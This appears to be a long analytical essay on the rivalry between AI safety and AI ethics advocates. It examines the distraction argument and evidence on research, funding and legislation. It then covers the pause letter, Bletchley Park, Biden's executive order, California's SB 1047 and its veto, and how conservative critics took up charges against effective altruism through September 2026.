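Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics, and 609 that mixed the two. If safety research had drawn many researchers away from AI ethics, the ethics literature should be much smaller than the safety literature.

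Each field accounts for a little under 3% of the 102,329 papers the conferences published in those years. The first place to look for what keeps AI ethics short of researchers is probably the other 94%, much of which is work on making AI more capable or more useful.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied whether the two fields work together, and concluded that they seldom do. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. The links between the fields are concentrated in a few researchers, with 58% of the shortest co-author chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers running through the best-connected 1% of authors. Most of that concentration reflects how AI researchers publish in general, since the figure was still about 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also classified half of the authors with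 two or more papers as mixed, so "schism", their word for the divide, seems rather strong.

Separation between safety and ethics research does not show that one has drawn people away from the other. Detecting displacement would require tracking individuals to see whether people who had published on fairness moved to safety after 2023, or whether new doctoral students chose safety when they would once have chosen ethics. The category of safety is also much broader than extinction, because it includes work on making today's chatbots harder to misuse.

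The evidence on funding is weaker, because there is no good series of totals that defines the two fields consistently and covers the years before and after 2023. Such a series would be hard to compile, since someone would have to decide whether to count an AI company's security staff as safety researchers, or a sociologist's university salary as AI ethics funding.

Individual grants show that some ethics organisations kept raising money. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose from about $110,000 under a 2021 grant to about $440,000 under an August 2023 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million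 for work on AI's present harms, but didn't say over how many years. These grants make it hard to believe that talk of extinction quickly cut off the field's money, but they don't show what happened to smaller groups or how much more the field might have raised without it.

### Legislators' time

Nobody seems to have measured how legislators divide their time between extinction risk and present harms, so the evidence consists of examples. Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued seven months after the pause letter, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as dangerous models. Between June and November of that year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, electoral interference and deepfakes. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so a member can do it while giving most of their attention to something else.

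California provides better evidence because it passed laws. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. Whatever attention the legislature gave to extinction, it still passed laws on present harms.

Distraction by talk of extinction also doesn't explain the Trump administration's retreat from rules on bias, because the administration publicly dismissed warnings of catastrophe.

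### The premises of the argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) state the distraction argument with explicit premises. They first attribute four effects to talk of existential risk. Such talk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The next premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. It follows that such talk does distract from present harms, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

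Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment did grow, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Companies still react quickly to present embarrassments. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". The paper also cites Newsom's decisions and Biden's order as evidence about politicians.

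They also reject the idea that attention is a fixed quantity, and suggest that worrying about one danger from AI can make people more alert to others. They find the argument's claims "largely unsupported", but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer who spends money on removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

Their analysis is useful mainly because they ask for causes, which critics often skip. But it presents the four effects together, although a critic needs only one. If politicians really did neglect discrimination because they were worried about extinction, that alone would be a distraction, whatever happened to investment. Much of the evidence is also anecdotal or dates from 2023, including the Google search trends that the paper cites to show steady or growing interest in AI ethics. One of the seven authors works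 for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, and that is a reason to check the evidence. It is limited but mostly sound.

Better data might not end the dispute. Bristow and colleagues point out that even the disagreement over whether resources are zero-sum stems from the camps' different estimates of the danger. Someone who considers a loss of control nearly impossible will think money spent on preventing it is wasted, even if none of it came from AI ethics. That objection is about waste rather than distraction, and only evidence about the danger itself can answer it.

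### Elite agendas and donor money

The ordinary people in Hoes and Gilardi's study still worried about bias and job losses after reading about extinction. But ordinary people don't award research grants or write companies' safety rules, and a company's if-then safety policy can omit discrimination even when its customers worry about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were a person, says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open who sets institutions' agendas and where money, expertise and regulators' attention go.

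Critics have a plausible explanation for why elites might differ from the public. Bristow and colleagues report the ethicists' view that AI is unlikely to harm rich and powerful people unless it harms everyone else first, so extinction is the only AI danger that threatens them personally. The critics add that safety advocates have been better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. Safety advocates dispute that they have more resources.

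Each side can cite official documents. Roytburg and Miller say that the government-commissioned International AI Safety Report concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics focus on bias and ignore catastrophe.

Experts as a group don't seem fixated on extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 risks worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power and by disinformation. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems were chosen by 21.6%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading worries were far from a consensus. But a five-year horizon favours nearer dangers, and these experts don't necessarily decide what donors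 fund.

A million dollars from Moskovitz for research on runaway AI takes money from AI ethics only if he might otherwise have given it to AI ethics. It is hard to know what donors would have done, but effective altruists who lost interest in AI would be more likely to buy malaria nets. Safety work is more likely to draw people and public money away from present harms. A graduate who accepts a safety fellowship might otherwise have spent those years auditing hiring software, and a government that opens an institute to test for catastrophic dangers may have less left for enforcing discrimination law. To find out, researchers would have to ask the graduates and trace the budgets, and no published study appears to have done either.

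## What each camp did about the pause letter, Bletchley Park and SB 1047

The disputes over the pause letter, Bletchley Park and SB 1047 in 2023 and 2024 produced enough open letters to show what AI ethicists and accelerationists each asked for, and whether they ever asked for anything together. The letters are clearer evidence than donations because signers make their position public, while donors seldom reveal what else they might have funded.

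### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. If the companies didn't agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for a regulator for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks that identify synthetic media, liability for the harm AI causes, and public money for safety research.

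By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Bengio, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. So did several technology ethicists, including Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, and Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of AI and technology ethics in Paris. Some of the best-known ethicists attacked the letter, but these signatures show that it didn't neatly divide ethicists from catastrophic-risk advocates.

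The pause letter's first note cites the "stochastic parrots" paper as evidence that AI could pose profound risks to humanity. Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, disowned the letter within days. In a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, they agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They blamed longtermism, and complained that the letter ignored the harms AI was already causing, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power.

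That complaint is too strong, because the signatories did ask whether machines should flood the public with propaganda or take away fulfilling jobs, and they wrote that unelected technology leaders must not decide such things. The four critics had a better case on remedies. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products produce. Such laws would have covered GPT-4, which the pause would have left on sale unchanged because it applied only to more powerful systems. The critics also wanted gig workers, artists, migrants and others affected by AI to have a say in the rules.

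Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Without a definition, a company could have kept training a new model and claimed it fell below the threshold.

The four authors rejected the idea that "our only choice is how fast to run" because they wanted the law to influence what companies build as well as how quickly. They didn't argue that laboratories should carry on building larger models. Accelerationists objected to the pause itself. Häggström counts Andreessen, LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen among those whose greatest fear about AI is that too much caution will slow or stop it.

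People who read only the headlines could easily have missed this difference. Fox Business put the word "Fearmongering" in the headline of *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, from which readers would learn that experts disliked the letter but not that the same experts wanted tougher laws. The leading laboratories didn't pause as the letter had asked.

### The Bletchley Park summit

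The British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, the government's representative, had announced that only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Ministers and technology executives took many of the places.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised it with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories.

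The signatories made both the distraction and regulatory capture arguments. They called the summit a closed event that paid too much attention to "remote 'existential risks'" from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harms were an algorithm that fires a worker and a lender that judges a borrower by postcode. However, they asked for an equal seat at the table rather than the summit's cancellation, and wrote that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

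Some civil society organisations and scholars did get into the Bletchley Park summit, and a dozen of them issued their own statement, published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They wanted binding law, with independent tests at every stage of a system's development and use, penalties for companies that break the rules, and compensation for people harmed. They also wanted AI tested where people use it, because a laboratory test can't show how an employer or a welfare office will treat a program's answers.

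Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI, and the Algorithmic Justice League signed this statement. So did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. AI ethicists and people concerned with catastrophe thus acted together at an event that critics often cite as proof of their rivalry.

Mitchell, who was in Washington that week, went further than the signatories. She told Scientific American, in *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, that organising regulation around risks of any kind might help companies too much. She became suspicious when she saw how readily companies accepted that approach. She wanted lawmakers to start from people's rights and ask how to protect them, instead of listing what might go wrong with a technology.

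On the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to keep discussing how to use AI safely. South Korea and France would host the next meetings. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, which was a gain for catastrophic-risk advocates. The civil society groups did not get the binding rules they wanted.

### A shared defence of open models

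The clearest joint action between AI ethicists and accelerationists was Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October, the day before the summit. It concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can download and modify the model. The statement eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. Raji, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Amba Kak of AI Now and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane signed it, as did LeCun, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng and Anjney Midha of Andreessen's venture firm, a16z.

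The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight corporate control of AI could prevent large-scale harm, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. Each camp had its own reasons to sign. Researchers who look for bias need access to the models, start-ups want models they can build on cheaply, and LeCun's employer, Meta, released its own models for others to use.

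This meets the test for joint action, but only on a narrow point. The signatories didn't dismiss the danger of catastrophe or oppose regulation in general, and they acknowledged disagreeing about how companies should release open models. Midha's signature didn't commit his firm.

The statement does conflict with a policy that many catastrophic-risk advocates favour, which is keeping the weights of some models private. Advocates who expect dangerous models soon would want this because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The signatories replied that outside scrutiny makes technology safer. That argument is persuasive for a model whose main fault is bias, since researchers can find and publish the fault, but much less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a published warning wouldn't take the model away from the person using it.

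### What each camp gained from Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day of the letter to Sunak. The order gave catastrophic-risk advocates a rule requiring any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report the training and its safety test results to the government.

The order gave AI ethicists a gain by telling federal agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms, including those that landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors use. This built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in 2022 under the sociologist Alondra Nelson. She later signed the attendees' statement at Bletchley and Mozilla's statement on openness. The order also told the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarks, which both camps had asked for.

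The order did not settle how to treat open models. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that it could have "huge repercussions" for open-source AI. The Commerce Department was to study the subject, and during its consultation Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged great caution about restricting open models. In July 2024 an agency of the department advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. Start-ups, investors and many AI ethicists had wanted this recommendation.

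When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he ended both its reporting rule and its instructions on discrimination, which had been a gain for the ethicists.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, dealt only with catastrophic harm. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, submit them to California's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing service, CalCompute, for researchers and small companies.

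Its rules on liability were narrower than many opponents suggested. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, list four conditions that all had to hold before a developer had to pay under the bill:

- The model caused or materially enabled mass casualties, $500 million in damage from an attack or crime of certain kinds, or some equally grave harm.
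- The model had cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, which no existing model had done.
- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have served the same purpose.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

Under SB 1047, for example, a developer would not have been liable if a terrorist used a covered model to find instructions that were already in a public textbook. It also would not have been liable for a hiring program that rejected Black applicants, even if the developer had been careless. Someone who believed the law should deal with present harms first could fairly complain that the bill did nothing about them.

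The bill changed a good deal in the legislature. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual reports and advise the attorney general. The final version had a Board of Frontier Models instead. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Wiener made some of the changes to accommodate opposition that arose from false claims, such as that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe.

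### Investors, laboratories, unions and academics

Venture investors led the opposition to SB 1047. a16z warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment (Fortune, 2024). The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). R Street, a free-market think tank, organised a coalition letter about the cost of compliance.

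Google predicted that SB 1047 would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. Anthropic at first refused to support the bill unless Wiener removed rigid or ambiguous rules. Microsoft told KQED that it had no position.

Three groups with different causes co-sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund works on catastrophic risk, Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality, and Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. A California State Senate press release quotes the first two. The left-wing magazine The Nation (2024) also defended the bill. *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*, a forum post, lists labour unions among the supporters, but this is weak evidence because unions usually announce their positions themselves.

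Academics disagreed about SB 1047, often over its effect on open models. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford thought it would badly harm academic research, small technology companies and open-source work, and Ion Stoica of Berkeley was the first of 228 signatories on an open letter asking for a veto. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* includes a comment from LeCun urging policymakers not to listen to "fringe AI doomers".

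Some opponents of SB 1047 also sounded like AI ethicists. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who wanted a narrower bill on "specific near-term harms". If Wiener had written that narrower bill, accelerationists would probably have opposed it too, since Andreessen considers rules against biased output a form of censorship.

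### Ethics scholars on both sides of SB 1047

Ethics scholars took different positions on the bill. At least three researchers who work on present harms signed the academics' letter supporting it. Hany Farid of Berkeley studies deepfakes, Lydia Liu of Princeton has studied the effects of fairness rules in lending, and Pratyusha Ria Kalluri of Stanford writes about how AI shifts power. Hinton and the effective altruist philosophers MacAskill and Ord also signed. The signatories wrote that they had different views of the risks, so their support doesn't show that all of them expected a catastrophe.

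Gebru and Bender didn't sign that letter, and neither appears to have campaigned publicly against the bill. This is only weak evidence of what they thought of the bill, because they may have disliked both its priorities and the companies opposing it.

The opposition closest to AI ethics came from organisations that defend open models. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024) joined EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist. They argued that open models help regulators and researchers check for risks and protect civil rights, and that it was unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for what every user does, just as nobody expects the maker of a word processor to prevent ransom notes. They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance", the safety standard in the bill as it then stood, and offered to help improve the bill. After the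 bill passed, Mozilla restated its concerns and in its commentary cited Y Combinator's founders and Ng as fellow critics.

Russell and colleagues, who supported the bill, answered the word processor comparison by pointing out that the bill required only reasonable care. They argued that those best able to prevent a disaster should bear its cost. A ransom note also doesn't require an advanced word processor, whereas the bill covered only harm that a weaker tool couldn't have enabled.

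Opponents did quote ethics scholars, and the clearest examples come from Democrats. Zoe Lofgren represented part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she wrote that his bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). To support her claim that there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, she cited a paper on open models that Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", wrote with colleagues.

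Twelve days later two Democrats, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the California assembly. They cited Bender's testimony to Lofgren's committee, a 2020 paper by Raji and Roel Dobbe about disagreements in AI safety research, and Mozilla's joint statement in defence of openness. They said Bender's testimony "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions. They were using scholars' general criticisms against a bill that the cited works didn't discuss. Bender had testified in October 2023, before the bill existed, and the 2020 paper was older still.

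Other opponents then cited Lofgren as an authority. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted her objections. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, in the newsletter From the New World, objected to "punishing AI research" and quoted her when it set out the bill's main problems. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. Khanna wanted rules to protect workers and limit misinformation but thought this bill would punish small businesses.

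### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulating only large and expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial, because it ignored where people used a system and whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

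Neither argument is a strong reason to have no law on catastrophe. If small models can be dangerous too, legislators could write a second rule for them. Where a program is used matters a great deal in hiring, but someone who wants to build a weapon won't register as a high-risk user. Russell and colleagues had already asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to inflict massive damage.

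Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as investors wanted, but he didn't accept the accelerationist view that the state should stay out of AI either. He disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with ethicists as well as technology experts. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on known risks from AI in the previous 30 days.

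### Whether ethics criticism changed the decisions

| Dispute | Did ethics critics and accelerationists want the same outcome? | Did ethics criticism change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | No. The ethicists wanted new laws, while accelerationists wanted companies free to continue | There is no sign of it, and laboratories had commercial reasons to continue anyway |
| Bletchley Park | No on binding rules, but some in both camps wanted to keep models open | No visible effect. The letter to Sunak came two days before the summit |
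| Executive order | No on discrimination, but yes on open models | The ethicists' own proposals shaped the order. Nothing shows that their attacks on extinction warnings did |
| SB 1047 | Only in part. Some ethicists supported the bill, while defenders of open models shared investors' objections | Possibly, through Lofgren, but nobody has shown that it decided the veto |

Part of the evidence that academic criticism influenced SB 1047 is a shared phrase. In her letter of 7 August, Lofgren supported governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words in his veto message when describing federal work on national security. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and suggests that whoever drafted the message had read her letter or something based on it. Lofgren cited Kapoor in that letter and Bender in the next, so academic criticism could plausibly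 have reached the governor's office through her.

The shared phrase is weak evidence that AI ethics critics changed Newsom's decision. He named no ethics scholar and didn't argue that fear of catastrophe distracted legislators from discrimination. His point about where people use AI resembles what the civil society groups had said at Bletchley, but some opponents of the bill also wanted to regulate applications instead of models, so he could have taken it from them. He began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Three of the largest laboratories, the main venture investors and eight members of Congress from his own party opposed the bill, so he had enough reasons to veto it without any arguments from AI ethics.

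## Whether the right took its arguments from the left

In the dispute over SB 1047, the politicians who cited AI ethics scholars against a safety bill were Democrats. Resemblance alone can't show whether the right did the same, so a charge counts as borrowed only if it meets three conditions:

- Critics on the left and the right make the same specific claim, and don't merely use the same word.
- The left made the claim first.
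- A citation, a quotation or a named source links the later version to the earlier one.

If both sides took the claim from a third party, such as a newspaper, they share a source. If nothing links the two sides' arguments, they are parallel. Writers sometimes take ideas without giving credit, so this test gives only a minimum for the amount of borrowing. The table applies the test to six common charges against catastrophic-risk advocates.

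| Charge | On the left | On the right | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cult | Torres, 2023: a secular religion with its own heaven | Andreessen, June 2023: an apocalypse cult | None | Parallel argument |
| Eugenics | Torres, January 2023: descent from transhumanism and race science | A conservative newsletter, 2026: Singer's views on newborns | Only the word | Parallel argument |
| Donor network | Left-wing shows and blogs, October 2023 | Conservative news sites, October 2023; Sacks, November 2025 | Politico and Weiss-Blatt | Shared source |
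| Industry hype | Gebru and colleagues, March 2023: fear makes products look powerful | Sacks, November 2025: somebody is manufacturing the public's distrust | None | Parallel argument at most |
| Regulatory capture | Raji, 13 October 2023 | A right-wing magazine, 14 October 2023 | It quotes Raji | Documented borrowing |
| Future people above living ones | Torres, June 2023 | White House memo, September 2026 | Longtermists' own writings | Shared source |

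Only regulatory capture passes, and Andreessen had already made that argument four months before Raji did.

### Politico's report on congressional fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks across Washington (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Three senators who led on AI legislation for Schumer each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and the government.

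The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowships. An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico that his organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

Politico quoted Raji, who would sign the civil society statement at Bletchley Park a few weeks later. She called the focus on extinction "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and wanted lawmakers to deal with privacy, misinformation and copyright. She also objected to licences because only a few companies could meet the requirements, which would entrench existing monopolies.

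The next day, Miguel (2023) repeated both of Raji's points in The New American, a right-wing magazine, naming her and crediting Politico, so the borrowing is documented. But whereas Raji opposed one kind of rule and wanted others, Miguel concluded by accusing Open Philanthropy of cultivating fear to justify "more government control". He also wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 billion from Open Philanthropy, almost certainly a mistake for $5.2 million.

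The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire whose articles other publishers can reprint for free, also covered the report. Its reporter wrote that AI researchers had criticised talk of existential risk for distracting from more urgent issues, and again credited Politico. The distraction argument therefore reached conservative readers in 2023, and they were told where it came from.

Left-wing outlets used the same report. TYT (2023), a progressive online show, ran a segment on it the day it appeared. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) described Open Philanthropy's money as "laundered" through Horizon. These outlets blamed Silicon Valley, while the Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" and listed its founders' gifts to Democrats. Each side could learn about the fellows from the report rather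 than from the other side, so the donor charge counts as coming from a shared source.

In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner returned to Horizon in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article quotes Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, as saying "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress", the same quotation, brackets included, that Miguel had taken from Politico. It repeats the two-year-old complaint about conflicts of interest but doesn't mention the distraction argument or Raji, the ethicist who had given the complaint a wider meaning.

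The Examiner worried most about fellows who had worked on controls over chip exports to China. This was also new, since the ethicists had hardly raised the subject. The article's count of nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones undermines the idea of a purely Democratic operation. Some fellows had even published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

### Weiss-Blatt's research on the donors

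Sacks relied on someone else for the same charge, Weiss-Blatt, whose newsletter covers groups that warn of AI catastrophe. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote on X in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and cited her research. She had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, who had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk.

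Sacks named Weiss-Blatt as his source for the charge. She studies how the media cover technology and isn't a go-between for Gebru and Torres. The Reuters Institute has cited her work in its own criticism of AI hype, and critics of very different politics can use her figures.

The names in the TESCREAL paper also suggest that Sacks didn't rely on it. Gebru and Torres's list of billionaires includes all four donors whom Fortune mentions, but also Musk, Thiel, Altman and Andreessen. A Trump adviser who used the list would have had to explain why half the people on it were technology investors and executives much like himself, some of them his political allies.

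The research supports less than Sacks claimed. A billion dollars for study and mitigation includes a lot of laboratory research that the public never hears about. It is also hard to attribute anger over jobs, electricity bills and data centres to donors who worry about extinction, because other people stirred it up or residents felt it without prompting.

Conservative outlets kept developing the charge. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* described how donors linked to effective altruism pay the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and other newsrooms through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, emphasised that Moskovitz was a Democratic megadonor. In August 2026, a month before the Pentagon's post, Pirate Wires (2026), a site close to the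 tech right, warned that AI companies' stock market listings could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. Torres made a similar forecast about Anthropic's listing.

Critics on the left and right name different funders. David Z. Morris, a writer who draws on Gebru and Torres's paper, says Peter Thiel, one of the best-known investors on the American right, substantially funded the discussion of AI's existential risk. The Dossier describes the same discussion as belonging to a left-wing billionaire. Each side names the donor its readers already dislike, but both men gave money, at different times and in different amounts.

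Sacks's claim also conflicts with the left's argument that fear of AI helps the companies. He thinks the fear is turning the public against AI, which would hurt them. These are different complaints, even though the same warning could attract investors to a company and turn voters against it.

### Andreessen and the TESCREAL label

The tech right knew about TESCREAL. Torres reported that Andreessen's profile, for a while, read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList", alongside "accelerationist". The Center for Genetics and Society's reprint dates Torres's article to 15 June 2023, so Andreessen must have adopted the word by then, at about the time he published *Why AI Will Save the World*. Gebru and Torres's paper appeared ten months later. He had probably seen the term on Twitter, where Gebru often used it.

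Andreessen took the name "TESCREAL" from Gebru and Torres, a rare case in which someone on the right demonstrably borrowed from the left. He proudly applied to himself a label they had used as an accusation. He didn't repeat their argument about eugenics or untestable systems, so the episode fails the first condition.

Brennan points out that the term "TESCREAL" covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, which helps explain why later attacks on effective altruism avoid it. A conservative who used it to discredit Yudkowsky would also discredit Andreessen, one of the main investors behind the campaign against AI regulation. "Effective altruism" is a more convenient target because it leaves accelerationists out.

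### The September 2026 campaign

The Pentagon's slogan appeared on X on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay and six after Coxon's resignation. The time of posting, calculated from the post number in the link Scribner published, was 16:31 UTC, just after midday in Washington. On the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Trump telephoned a live event of the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and told the audience that AI would not be taking over the world.

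The full slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", came with a promise that the United States would continue to be "AI DOMINANT". The complaint is that the movement isn't patriotic enough, which AI ethicists don't argue. Three days later Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the slogan as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

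Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Hegseth's complaint is about who controls the military's technology, whereas many AI ethicists oppose autonomous weapons and would want the companies to resist him.

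The most detailed statement from the administration's allies was a memo that circulated inside the White House during the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo obtained it and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Amodei helped build the movement's network. Much of the memo was about subjects likely to offend conservatives, including abortion, veganism and legal protection for digital minds.

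The adviser's central charge was that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and, lately, possible machine minds over Americans. The charge about future people is the part of the campaign that most closely matches the left's critique. Torres made a similar objection in the June 2023 article, writing that longtermism implied protecting future people even "at the cost of neglecting or harming current-day people".

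But Torres and the memo's author were concerned about different living people. Torres's example was the 1.3 billion people in severe poverty, most of them outside rich countries, whose interests look tiny beside those of 10^58 imagined digital people. The memo's author was defending American families and listed concern for foreigners as one of the movement's faults. Effective altruists who buy malaria nets are closer to Torres than to the White House in their concern for foreigners.

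The adviser also did not need Torres to come up with the charge that longtermists put future people over present ones, because any hostile reader can draw it from what longtermists openly say about future people. Longtermists would dispute the word "over", since preventing extinction also saves everyone now alive.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied to the wider campaign in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said global health and development had long received much more of effective altruism's money than AI had, and conceded that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret.

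Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir and a Trump ally, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE. Sankar wrote on X in September that a new vanguard claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future, much as the old revolutionary one claimed to know where history had to go, and that both conclude that a small enlightened group must restrict everybody else for their own good.

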